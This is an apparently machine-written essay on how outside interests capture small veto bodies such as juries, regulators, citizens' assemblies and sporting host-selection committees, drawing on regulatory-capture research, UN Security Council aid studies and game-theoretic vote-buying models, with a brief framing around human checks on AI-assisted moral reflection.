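# Capture and Targeting of Deliberative Bodies That Hold a Veto

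## What a veto body is and how it can be captured

A veto body is a group whose refusal is enough to stop a proposal that others have prepared or approved. It usually cannot make proposals of its own, and often it cannot amend those it receives. Courts, regulators and parliaments all contain such groups. Because a few people have the final say, anyone who wants a particular outcome can focus on influencing them and ignore everyone else.

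The criminal jury is the most familiar veto body. A prosecutor proposes a conviction and the jurors can refuse it, but they cannot choose or change the charge. In common-law countries an acquittal normally ends the matter. A regulatory board that must approve a merger before two firms can join has much the same power, but its members serve for years and meet the same firms repeatedly. A citizens' assembly is a group of citizens chosen by lot (a method called sortition) who hear evidence, deliberate, and then recommend or decide. Most assemblies only recommend, and those with binding power are for now mainly a proposal. Samuel Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022) discusses plans for a chamber of randomly selected citizens that would approve or reject what an elected chamber sends it.

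Whether a body's authority is binding or advisory depends on what happens after it refuses. The Irish assemblies that preceded the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion could only recommend, and the voters decided by referendum. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot kill them. Bagg proposes a jury of citizens that reviews official decisions for signs of corruption and might either overturn a decision or only send it on for further review. The formal label can mislead, because an advisory committee has a veto in effect if the minister has never departed from its advice, and a board with a legal veto has rather little power if a proposal's sponsor can bring it back every month until a sitting approves it. So a designer should ask what stops when the members refuse, and for how long. Giving an assembly real power also makes it worth capturing, but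 Bagg reports that many reformers turned to such assemblies because critics had found purely advisory ones too weak to change much.

Capture occurs when a body's decisions come to serve an outside interest instead of the body's own purpose. An outside interest is a person, firm, state or movement that wants a particular decision and is not a member of the body. Bagg, in line with the wider theory of regulatory capture, uses "capture" to mean wealthy and powerful actors bending public policy to their advantage. That is a little narrow for a veto body, because a foreign state or a sincere moral movement with no money might also want the decision. Capture can be legal, as much of the capture of regulators is. Tampering, which means illicit influence on a member by bribe, threat or forbidden contact, is only one part of capture. Targeting is a broader term for directing influence at chosen members,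 or at a chosen body, because their decision is final.

No one can tell from a single outcome whether a veto body has been captured. Without any capture, a board may approve a merger the firms want because it is harmless, or a jury may acquit a guilty man because it misunderstood the evidence.

### Where the question about AI comes from

Interest in veto bodies among people who think about AI comes partly from moral philosophy. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the philosopher William MacAskill notes that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious. He argues that people today are probably making equally serious errors without noticing, so humanity ought to settle what is valuable before it makes choices it cannot undo, such as spreading to other stars. MacAskill calls this period the long reflection. The Global Priorities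 Institute, an Oxford research centre, suggested in its research agenda that it might last tens of thousands of years. MacAskill pictures perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, which he considers a trivial delay for a civilisation that may last billions of years.

Toby Ord gave the idea its best-known statement in *The Precipice* (2020). In the passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, humanity first reaches "existential security", a condition in which its long-term potential is safe, and only then takes its time to consider which future it wants. A review of *The Precipice* describes the same order. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill worries about "lock-in", the point at which one set of values comes to govern the future for good. In a passage reproduced in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if lock-in is coming anyway,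 people should push towards values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory".

None of these passages includes a veto for a small group or a requirement to think without AI. The institute's description allows for "improved cognitive ability", and MacAskill expects the people who reflect to be far more intelligent than people are now. In the interviews, he says he thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have AI systems do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps even devise new moral experiences, while people keep the judgement about right and wrong or hand it over gradually over a very long time.

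Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a much earlier version of a final human check. It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In case the design ran as intended and still did harm, one safeguard he considered was a "Last Judge", a person of unusual tolerance who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0. This is a pure veto, although one person holds it and it involves no deliberation.

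Yudkowsky was ambivalent about a Last Judge. "Should the past have a veto over the future?" he asked, and imagined Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Many would be horrified, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He was sure that something in any good future would horrify people now in the same way, so an honest judge might well veto a good future. He left the question of whether a Last Judge was necessary to later theory, and warned that one would be hard to set up safely. One of his safety worries was a version of capture. He imagined programmers with terrible values installing a judge, and wanted them to surround it with safeguards because a glimpse of a future they disliked would tempt them to meddle.

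The unassisted body, whose members deliberate and decide without AI advisers, goes further than Yudkowsky, who does not say that the judge must do without AI help. The reason for excluding AI advisers is independence. If people reached a moral conclusion after years of conversation with subtly biased AI systems, a second group that took the same advice would probably repeat their mistake, whereas a group that did not might catch it.

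*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) rejects the premise, arguing that people should pass most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and revise their values, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. On that view, an unassisted veto gives the weaker reasoner the final say. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* is more cautious. It grants that superintelligent advice could help people to reflect, but expects that some will not do so in time, or will avoid any reflection that threatens their identity or interests. This gives equal reason to doubt the conclusions that people reach with AI help and the people who would check those conclusions.

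A veto may also come too late. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the objection that removing nearly all existential risk would first require large, irreversible decisions, such as those about global governance or space settlement, which the reflection was meant to inform. If that is right, a single check at the end is not enough, and the body would have to meet early and repeatedly to consider very different kinds of questions. Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA excerpts, expects most of the suffering in bad futures to come from accidents that pass a point of no return, and little from plans that careful people adopt on purpose. A veto would not stop such accidents, because it applies only to proposals put to a vote.

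### Four routes to the members

Whatever the body is for, an outside interest can get at its decision in four ways.

An outside interest can capture a veto body by influencing who its members are. A firm that expects a hard ruling from a licensing board may persuade the minister to fill the next vacancy with a sympathetic former executive. The firm then doesn't need to bribe or argue with anyone, because the new member will vote its way out of conviction. Bagg observes that this can happen under both appointment and election, and that only random selection prevents it. A milder form of capture can happen without anyone planning it. If every member comes from the same professional class, they will share that class's blind spots, some of which will suit particular interests.

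An interested party can reward or threaten members once they are in place. A crude example is giving a juror cash. Among regulators, a more common reward is the prospect of a well-paid job, after they leave office, with a company they have treated favorably. This is hard to police because nobody has to mention the job.

A subtler way to capture a veto body is to control its briefing, which is everything members receive before they decide, including evidence, witnesses, summaries and the framing of the question. An assembly on a new airport may hear only from honest experts and still lean towards the airport because the developer's consultants wrote the cost summary that everyone relies on. Professional officials who depend on an industry for information often end up favouring it by default, and Bagg sees no reason to think ordinary citizens would resist better. He expects the staff who run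 a randomly selected legislature to become powerful political players, and therefore targets too.

The last route is to put outside pressure, real or simulated, on the members. Jurors who pass a shouting crowd each morning may conclude that the town will not forgive an acquittal. Members of an assembly may receive ten thousand messages that seem to come from worried neighbours but were all produced by one firm. Real protest is ordinary politics, but pressure becomes a problem when it is faked or when it frightens members out of judging the question in front of them. Bagg notes in the summary of his article that industry has for decades largely co-opted the procedures through which the public is supposed to comment on new regulations.

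A designer has to consider these routes together, because closing one often widens another. Sortition removes influence over appointments but brings in people who know less about the subject and so depend more on their briefing. Short terms leave less time for bribery but also increase that dependence. For this reason, Bagg would give randomly chosen citizens narrow questions that they can learn about in days, rather than general legislation.

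### Capture in two directions

People who worry about the capture of a veto body tend to focus on one threat, depending on the proposal. They worry about a manufacturer who wants a dangerous product to escape a veto, or an incumbent who wants a reform vetoed. Both may be present at once, and a protection against one can help the other.

The voting threshold, meaning the number of votes needed for a decision, determines how many members an outside interest must win over. Suppose a body has *n* members and *k* refusals stop a proposal. An opponent who starts with no allies on the body must win over *k* members. A supporter who starts with none must win over *n* − *k* + 1 to keep the refusals below *k*. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so changing *k* cannot make both tasks harder. In a body of twelve where one refusal suffices, the supporter needs all twelve members and the opponent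 needs one. If stopping the proposal takes seven refusals, the opponent needs seven and the supporter six. A body therefore has two capture costs, where a capture cost is the least an outside interest must spend to be sure of the decision it wants, and a designer needs to quote both to describe the risk fully.

Deadlines work in a similar way. Under some merger rules, a deal goes ahead if the regulator has not objected by a fixed date. This protects the firms from a rival who wants to delay the case indefinitely, but it also rewards them for sending the regulator more documents than it can review in time. Standards of proof involve the same tradeoff. Requiring members to have more evidence before they may refuse makes it harder for a disappointed competitor to exploit the veto, but it also makes a corrupt winner safer.

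Which direction matters more depends on what can be undone. A body can usually reconsider a proposal it wrongly refused, but it cannot reverse a wrong approval of something irreversible, and the long reflection is about irreversible choices. This gives some reason to fear the withheld veto more, though not a conclusive one, because delay can also do lasting harm and existing arrangements have rich defenders. Bagg, who favours citizen oversight, says the most serious concern about his own model is that any additional veto player may obstruct progressive reforms and entrench the status quo.

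### Easy to reach, easy to watch

Both sides of the central dispute about small veto bodies accept that the members are few. Pessimists argue that this makes them easier to target. An outside interest that wants to sway a national electorate must reach millions of people, and its success depends on the persuasion effect, the change in support among people who receive a message compared with similar people who do not. If that effect is small, the interest gains little. With a dozen members, the same interest can study each one, learn what that member fears or admires, and spend its whole budget on whichever vote is likely to be pivotal, that is, to change the outcome given how the others vote.

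Optimists reply that a small body is easier to protect because it has few members. Nobody can shield a whole electorate from advertising or check who has been talking to it, but courts routinely do something close to this for jurors. Bagg mentions anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial. He argues that people with no political career to advance can still be bribed or threatened, but that this is much easier to police than the quiet incentives that work on officials. Leaving a decision to the wider public is not safe either. Bagg recounts that technology companies in California spent hundreds of millions of dollars to pass a ballot initiative that denied benefits to millions of their workers.

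Both arguments are sound within limits, so the answer depends on whether protection improves faster than access as a body gets smaller, and on who does the protecting. Clerks, facilitators and guards have the closest contact with members, and an interested party that cannot reach the members will try these staff next. Bagg's optimism is also conditional. It applies to a body that meets for days or weeks to decide a yes-or-no question, with criteria fixed in advance and an advocate on each side, and he offers it as a model that deserves a trial. A body that had to judge whether humanity's moral conclusions were fit to act on would face a vast question with no agreed criteria. Its members would need long preparation, which Bagg thinks exposes randomly chosen citizens to manipulation.

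## Estimating what the veto is worth and who will try to influence it

Before choosing any safeguard, a designer needs a rough figure for what each outside interest could gain by interfering. The calculation starts with the value to the interest of the decision it wants. Multiply that by the change in probability that interference can buy, then subtract the expected penalty, which is the chance of discovery times what discovery would cost. If *G* is the gain, Δ*p* the change in probability, *q* the chance of discovery and *F* the cost of discovery, the most that an interest could sensibly spend is

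*G* × Δ*p* − *q* × *F*

In an invented example, a board of 15 must approve a merger worth $200 million to the firms, and approval takes eight votes. Each member is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. Bribing one member changes the outcome only if the other 14 split seven to seven, which happens about 21% of the time, and if the member would otherwise have voted no, which is true in half of those cases. The bribe therefore raises the chance of approval from 50% to about 60.5%, a gain worth about $21 million. If the firms face a 10% risk of discovery and discovery would cost them $50 million, the expected penalty is $5 million. The firms would therefore expect to profit from any bribe below about $16 million, and the member may accept far less, for reasons that depend on the voting rule.

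A designer who finds that a single bribe would lose money has not shown that the body is safe, because the firms could bribe several members at once. On a board that leans against the merger, where each member has only a 20% chance of voting for it, an even split among the other 14 is so rare that one bribe is worth about $1.5 million, well below the expected penalty. If the firms bribe five members, however, approval needs only three of the remaining ten votes, and its chance rises from under 1% to about 32%. That change is worth $64 million, while the expected penalty is only about $20 million, even if each bribe carries its own 10% risk of discovery.

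Legal influence can pay even better. If the firms facing the evenly divided board pay for a study that raises every member's chance of voting for the merger from 50% to 55%, the chance of approval rises by about 15 points, more than if they controlled one member's vote. That increase is worth $31 million, with no penalty to subtract because the influence is legal.

These figures assume that members vote independently. In a body that deliberates, a respected member may sway several others, so buying that member would be worth more than one vote. The gain from the decision is also hard to estimate. For a listed company, a designer can look at how far the share price moves on news about the decision. For a moral movement, spending on similar campaigns gives a minimum. Some interests, such as foreign governments, face almost no penalty because they can usually keep their agents out of reach of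 the courts. The designer should repeat the exercise for those who want the proposal refused, since the cost of capturing the board may differ between approval and refusal.

### Who turns up

Suppose the merger would also cost ten million households $20 each. Together they would lose $200 million, as much as the firms would gain, but no household would spend a day at a hearing to save $20.

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on a shared interest, even if they all agree about what they want and how to get it. Each would enjoy the result without helping, and one person's help makes almost no difference. Economists and political scientists had commonly assumed that such groups would act. Olson allowed for exceptions where someone forces members to contribute or offers a separate reward to those who do. Small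 groups may act without either, but he expected them to do less than would be best for the group, and the members with the most at stake to contribute more than their share.

Sociologists have disputed the emphasis on numbers. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Soc 626 Interests and the Problem of Collective Action*, a course page, describes Olson's argument as misleading though still widely cited as true, and lists a proof that his equations do not depend on group size. The merger example supports this. A household stays at home because $20 is worth less to it than a day of its time, and it would do so even if only a thousand households were affected. A supermarket chain that could lose $30 million would turn up however many households were affected. A designer should therefore look for the largest single stakes on each side and pay less attention to the totals.

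Olson thought his theory was of little use for studying religious and philanthropic groups, whose members may not be pursuing their own interests. A body that had to judge humanity's moral conclusions would probably hear from many such groups, and his theory would be little help in predicting which ones.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He took from Olson the point that a small group of producers organises more easily than its customers (ProMarket, 2021). His leading example was the American quota on imported oil, which he said cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. By his figures, the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but it preferred the quota because a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners to share it.

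Stigler was confident that a direct and informed vote would have rejected the quota. But a country can't hold a national vote on every such question, and a voter has little reason to study a policy that costs each person a few dollars. Voters leave these decisions to representatives, who need money and support to stay in office. An industry can offer representatives both, and can back their rivals if they refuse.

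A veto body that meets on a single question removes part of this problem. Its members, unlike ordinary voters, have the time and the duty to learn about the oil quota. But the refiners would still send experts to address them, and the motorists would not. Unless someone recruits and pays a capable advocate for the motorists, the members may be well informed about only one side of the case.

Concentrated interests sometimes meet concentrated opposition. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Stigler reports that Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks serving one railway station, but only 7,000 on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Farmers who owned trucks pushed for looser limits. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where there were more trucks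 on farms, where the average rail journey was longer and trucks therefore threatened the railways less, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheeled trucks. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results. Over half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

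### How much capture has anyone shown?

Stigler's article became the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase there. Much of the later work is theoretical. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), which emphasizes utilities, reviews the evidence and the models in which firms influence regulators through future jobs, selective information and coercion. Dal Bó judged the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture to be scarce.

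Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people often assert capture without proving it. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to become friendlier to the railways over time and to shield them from harsher laws. The letter shows only what one interested lawyer predicted, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that the commission was captured.

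Another supposed classic case of capture is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the band of frequencies available for broadcasting. Historians have commonly blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. But Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, report that Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the records and found essentially no evidence for this. Every major group, including listeners and radio makers, supported the refusal, so the stations had no need to press for it.

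Every decision benefits somebody. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that inferring capture from who gained is nearly circular. Carpenter and Moss also point to innocent reasons why an agency might favour an industry. A conscientious regulator in a technically complex field may have to depend on firms for information, or elected politicians may have given the agency a pro-industry purpose. In the same book, Christopher Carrigan argues that politicians did this with the American office that oversaw offshore drilling.

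Carpenter and Moss therefore want evidence that the industry intended and caused a shift away from the public interest, a test that New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls exceptionally demanding. Capture that leaves no evidence of intent will often fail this test. Carpenter and Moss themselves describe "cultural capture", in which regulators sincerely adopt an industry's worldview and favour the industry without any deal. Researchers who accept a lower standard find more capture. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, reviewed recent studies of banks and judged the findings consistent with capture, which is a weaker claim than ruling out other explanations.

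A captured body may still be worth having. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new agency, and "weak" if it reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. This is somewhat reassuring for a designer, because a veto that outside interests sometimes influence may still stop many bad proposals. It is less reassuring if the body exists to prevent one irreversible mistake, because the body then has no other decisions that could make up for a single failure.

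### Pressure follows the seat

A better test of whether outside interests target a small body would compare the same people with and without a seat on it. The United Nations Security Council allows this comparison for countries. Five of its 15 seats are permanent, and the other ten go to countries that serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it.

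Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid developing countries received while they held a rotating seat with the aid they received at other times. They used figures for American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001, and allowed for yearly changes in total aid and for regional trends. On average, a seat brought a country 59% more American aid and 8% more UN aid. The American increase is significant only at the 10% level, and the UN increase is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

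The stronger evidence comes from comparing quiet years with busy ones. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. When the council was least in the news, its rotating members received essentially no extra American aid. In the most newsworthy years they received almost 170% more American aid and 53% more UN aid. The typical developing country on the council could expect an extra $16 million from the United States, or $45 million in an important year. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead and cannot know whether a war will break out during their term, so the kind of country that wins a seat is unlikely to explain this pattern.

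The timing also supports this explanation. American aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country was elected to a seat, rose in the election year, stayed up during the term and then returned to about its earlier level. If a seat had merely made the world aware of a country's poverty, the increase should have lasted longer.

The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, because many countries received no American aid in some years, and a calculation based on logarithms makes a rise from zero look enormous. When Kuziemko and Werker dropped the years without aid, the increase in important years shrank to roughly 40%, though it remained statistically significant.

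The study also does not show that the money changed any votes. Kuziemko and Werker point out that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, and that governments count votes in advance and seldom put forward a resolution that will fail. The United States might have been rewarding countries that already agreed with it. A government could also try to influence votes by withdrawing aid. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

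A country on the council may have been worth paying even though its formal power was tiny. Kuziemko and Werker cite a standard index of voting power that gave each rotating member less than 0.2% of the total and each permanent member 19.6%. Such an index averages over every possible way the votes could fall, but a government that already has seven of the nine votes it needs next month cares only about getting two more.

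Some of the pressure may have gone through intermediaries. Among UN agencies, the increase was clearest at UNICEF, the children's fund, whose directors had all been American. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a later working paper that uses voting records from 1960 to 2015, argues that the United States gives aid directly to countries its voters like and channels favours to less popular ones through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Someone who watched only direct payments to members would miss these indirect favours.

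### Hosts for the Olympics and the World Cup

Sporting bodies that select hosts choose among bidders rather than hold a simple veto, but they also give a few people control over a prize worth billions. In 1995, the International Olympic Committee (IOC), which had about a hundred members, gave the 2002 Winter Games to Salt Lake City. Late in 1998, reporters revealed that the city's bid committee had been paying the university costs of a member's daughter. Investigators later found that members and their relatives had received cash, medical care, travel and jobs, worth about $1 million in total. The IOC expelled six members and four more resigned. American prosecutors charged two leaders of the bid with fraud and related offences, but a judge acquitted them in 2003.

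The IOC responded by setting up an ethics commission and banning members from visiting bidding cities, but members kept the final vote. In 2019, a former governor of Rio de Janeiro state told a Brazilian court that he had paid about $2 million for IOC members' votes on the host of the 2016 Games. Several of the people he accused denied it.

The executive committee of FIFA, football's world governing body, was much smaller, with 24 members. Weeks before its vote in December 2010, FIFA suspended two of them after undercover reporters filmed them apparently discussing money for votes. The remaining 22 gave the 2018 World Cup to Russia and the 2022 World Cup to Qatar. American prosecutors later alleged that several had taken bribes for their votes. Both host countries deny paying any. FIFA's own inquiry criticised the conduct of several bidders, but FIFA did not reopen the decision.

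In 2013, FIFA moved the choice of World Cup host to its full congress, in which each of more than 200 national associations has one vote. The congress first used this power in 2018, when a joint bid from Canada, Mexico and the United States beat Morocco by 134 votes to 65. FIFA published how each association voted.

Nobody knows whether the larger electorate has been harder to influence. No comparable bribery scandal has emerged from the 2018 vote, but that is a single contest, and the number of voters was not the only change. The ballot was also open, and a wave of arrests had made people in football more careful. The IOC's experience suggests that having a hundred voters is not enough protection by itself.

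Another weakness of a large electorate is that a smaller body may control its options, as happened with the 2030 and 2034 World Cups. In 2023, FIFA's council, the successor to the executive committee, settled on a single bid for 2030. It accepted bids for 2034 only from Asia and Oceania and gave countries less than a month to express interest. Only Saudi Arabia entered for 2034. In December 2024 the congress had one bid to consider for each tournament, and it approved both by acclamation. An interest that wanted a particular host could therefore have concentrated on the council's 37 members.

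### Signs that a body will be a target

A designer who lacks the figures for a full calculation can still look for five warning signs.

- **High stakes.** A single firm, state or movement gains or loses heavily from the decision. A large total loss spread over millions of people does not produce the same pressure.
- **Finality.** No court, minister or later vote can easily reverse the result, so the interest only has to win once.
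- **Few members.** Each vote is more likely to be pivotal.
- **A known date.** The interest can plan its spending and approach members before protection begins. American aid to Security Council members rose in the year of their election, before most of them had cast a vote.
- **Few observers.** Nobody records whom the members meet or what their relatives receive, which lowers the risk of discovery. Press attention to the decision is no substitute, since the Security Council's members received the most extra aid in the years when newspapers covered it most.

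## Choosing the size, the voting rule and the secrecy of the vote

Adding members can make a small body harder to target, but this protection is weaker if each member's price falls as the body grows. A firm that must pay $1 million for each vote needs $2 million to win a majority of three, and $8 million to win a majority of 15. But a member of a large body knows that her vote will probably not change the result, so she has less reason to hold out and may accept a lower price.

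### How a buyer can win for nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) works out the extreme case. Three neighbours jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses, which would cost each neighbour θ. The sale goes through if at least two of them vote yes, and without interference all three would vote no. The developer promises to pay each neighbour slightly more than θ if that neighbour's yes vote turns out to be decisive, and nothing otherwise.

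Writing ε for the small extra amount, one neighbour's gains and losses look like this:

| How the other two vote | She votes no | She votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | ε |
| Both yes | −θ | −θ |

If the other two agree with each other, her vote makes no difference. If they split, her vote decides the sale, and the payment more than covers her loss. Voting yes is therefore never worse than voting no and is sometimes better, which game theorists call a weakly dominant strategy. The other two neighbours face the same payoffs, so all three vote yes. The sale would still have gone through if any one of them had voted no, so no vote was decisive and the developer owes nothing.

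A later version, Dal Bó (2004), also titled *Bribing Voters*, adds a penny for any yes vote, which makes voting yes strictly better in every row. Even if the neighbours all promise one another to vote no, each gains by breaking the promise. To prevent this, they would need a binding agreement, such as one that makes anyone who votes yes pay the others.

A single owner would have demanded at least θ for the land. The three neighbours together lose 3θ and receive three pennies. Dal Bó extends the result to bodies of any size and to any voting threshold short of unanimity, as long as the buyer makes the offer to at least one more member than she needs. On a board of 15 where approval takes eight votes, nine offers are enough. The scheme fails under unanimity because every yes vote is decisive, so the buyer has to pay everyone.

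The result depends on the strong assumptions that members believe the buyer's promises, that the buyer can see how each member voted, and that members care only about the outcome and the money. Dal Bó relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

Credibility is a fairly weak requirement. Suppose the neighbours ignore any set of offers that adds up to more than the developer stands to gain. She can still win for almost nothing if her gain exceeds the combined losses of at least one pair of neighbours. She has to be able to afford a majority without actually paying one, so a reputation for wealth saves her money. She does not need to know each neighbour's exact loss, as long as she knows an upper limit and can credibly promise that much.

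The special reward for decisive votes matters much more, and Dal Bó (2007) calls it a key condition in the published *Bribing Voters*. If the developer can only promise a fixed sum for a yes vote, she must spend 2θ to be sure that two neighbours will accept however the others vote. On a larger body with an odd number of members, *N*, she must spend (*N* + 1)/2 × θ, so the cost rises with the size of the body. A promise that depends on everyone else's vote is also hard to explain discreetly, and Dal Bó accepts that it may provoke more argument than a simple offer.

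### Why three bribes can cost less than two

Simple bribes can also become cheap if members are unsure what their colleagues will do. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a buyer who publicly offers members a fixed sum for voting yes. Members still care about the outcome, but each knows only her own loss. In the opening example, three members vote by majority, and each loss is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to be certain of winning, even if members respond to the offers in the way worst for the buyer.

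Suppose the buyer makes offers to only two members. The third votes no, so she needs both of the others. A member whose loss is close to 1 will refuse anything much less than 1, so to be certain of both votes she must offer 1 to each, at a total cost of 2.

Now suppose she makes offers to all three. Each member compares the bribe with her loss multiplied by the chance that her vote is decisive. If each of the others votes yes whenever her own loss is below some cutoff *v*, she does so with probability *v*. Exactly one of the two votes yes with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose own loss is exactly *v* therefore expects a yes vote to cost her

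*v* × 2*v*(1 − *v*) = 2*v*²(1 − *v*).

This expression reaches its maximum of 8/27 when *v* is 2/3. If each bribe is slightly higher than that, a member at any cutoff would rather take the money, so no cutoff is stable and everyone votes yes. The three bribes cost slightly more than 8/9 in total, which is less than half the cost of securing two members.

The cheapest plan always involves many more bribes than the threshold requires. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that the buyer should make offers to at least about one and a half times as many members as she needs, or to everyone if the body is too small for that. The more widely members' losses vary, the more of them she should approach. When losses vary as widely as in the example, she should make offers to everyone. If she needs *m* votes from *n* members, her cost in that case is

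*n* × C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) × (*m*/*n*)^*m* × (1 − *m*/*n*)^(*n* − *m*),

where C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) is the number of ways to choose *m* − 1 members from *n* − 1. On the board of 15 with a threshold of eight, this comes to about 1.62. Securing eight members outright would cost 8.

Even when the threshold rises in proportion to membership, the capture cost therefore rises more slowly. If the three-member body grows to 15 members and its threshold rises from two to ten, the cost rises from 0.89 to 2.14, while five times the original cost would be 4.44. In large bodies, the cost given by the formula grows roughly with the square root of the membership, so a body four times as large costs about twice as much to capture. Adding members without raising the threshold never increases the cost, because the buyer can ignore the new members.

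Requiring unanimity to pass a proposal removes the buyer's advantage here too. Each member can stop the proposal, so the buyer must pay each one as much as the largest loss any member could suffer. Doubling the membership therefore exactly doubles the capture cost.

It is less clear how far these results apply to illegal bribery, because the buyer's discount depends on members knowing about one another's offers. A member who hears only her own offer cannot trust the buyer's claim to have approached more people than necessary. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the buyer must then pay the full price to as many members as the threshold requires. The discount they describe applies better to open favours, such as a chief executive's small kindnesses to directors who expect a decision to pass anyway. Dal Bó's scheme works even when offers are secret, because voting yes is each member's best choice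 whatever the others have heard.

The order of voting also affects the cost of capture. If members vote aloud in a fixed order, the early ones can take their bribes and leave it to the later ones to reject the proposal. With losses spread evenly from 0 to 1, Louis-Sidois and Musolff put the cost at *n*/(*n* − *m* + 1). For three members and a majority, this is 1.5, compared with 0.89 when they vote simultaneously. Under majority rule, however, it stays below 2 for any number of members, while the cost under simultaneous voting keeps rising as members are added. By these formulas, for bodies with an odd number of members, voting in order makes capture more expensive up to 21 members and cheaper from 23 onwards.

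### Approaching members one at a time

A buyer can get a similar discount from a series of private deals if the other members learn of each one. In *Sequential Vote Buying*, Chen and Zápal (2019) study a leader who approaches members in turn and offers each a payment for committing to vote yes. Everyone can see which deals she has already made.

The three neighbours illustrate their argument. Suppose the developer stands to gain more than 2θ and has promised to pay when the vote takes place. If the first neighbour refuses, she can still afford to pay θ to each of the other two. Refusing would only delay the sale, so he accepts almost nothing for his vote. The developer now needs one more vote and has two neighbours left to ask. The next neighbour knows that the developer could turn to the last one instead, so he accepts almost nothing too.

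If she would gain only 1.5θ, promises fail. The first neighbour knows that his refusal would stop the sale, because the other two would cost her 2θ, so he demands the full θ. That leaves her a gain of only 0.5θ. The second neighbour sees that she could not afford to replace him and also demands θ, which makes the sale unprofitable.

Paying in advance solves her problem. Once she has paid the first neighbour θ, she cannot get it back, and one more vote would win her the full 1.5θ. She would therefore pay the third neighbour θ if the second refused, so the second settles for almost nothing and she wins for about θ. Whoever monitors the members therefore has reason to look closely at benefits they receive well before the vote, even if only one or two members receive anything large.

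### The puzzle of cheap bribes

Economists have long puzzled over a question Gordon Tullock asked in the early 1970s, which was why there was so little money in American politics when the policies at stake were worth so much. Dal Bó cites American data in which certain interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on politics. These models offer an explanation. If politicians think a policy will pass with or without them, they may well sell their support for very little.

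Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue instead that campaign contributions are mostly a form of political participation and consumption, not an attempt to buy policy, and that people give for much the same reasons they take part in politics in other ways. If so, the ratio of 10,000 is not a return on investment, because the donors did not buy the benefits. A designer who sees little spending around a body therefore cannot tell whether its members are cheap to buy or nobody is buying them.

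### Who gains from each voting rule

In a veto body, a voting threshold that obstructs one outside interest helps its opponent. Suppose that each of 12 members has an independent 5% chance of being corruptible, meaning that she would sell her vote for a bribe an outside interest could afford, and that the members who are not corruptible all vote against that interest. The table gives the chance that enough members are corruptible for an opponent to stop the proposal, and the chance that enough are corruptible for a supporter to pass it.

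| Refusals that stop the proposal | Members the opponent needs | Opponent's chance | Members the supporter needs | Supporter's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46% | 12 | Almost zero |
| 3 | 3 | 2% | 10 | 6 in a trillion |
| 7 | 7 | 5 in 10 million | 6 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 12 | 12 | Almost zero | 1 | 46% |

When one member can block a proposal, the rule strongly favours the proposal's opponents, who need to corrupt only one person. If each member of a body of twelve has a 95% chance of being incorruptible, there is still nearly an even chance that at least one can be bought. Criminal juries that must be unanimous to convict have this weakness. The American union leader Jimmy Hoffa avoided prison for years with the help of jury tampering, according to Musolff's *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*. But the same rule makes it almost impossible to get a bad proposal passed through bribery.

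If all 12 members must refuse a proposal to block it, its supporter needs to win over only one of them. Few designers would choose this rule deliberately, but they can create it by accident, for example by letting a company apply to any one of 12 judges for a permit. The company then only has to find one judge who will say yes.

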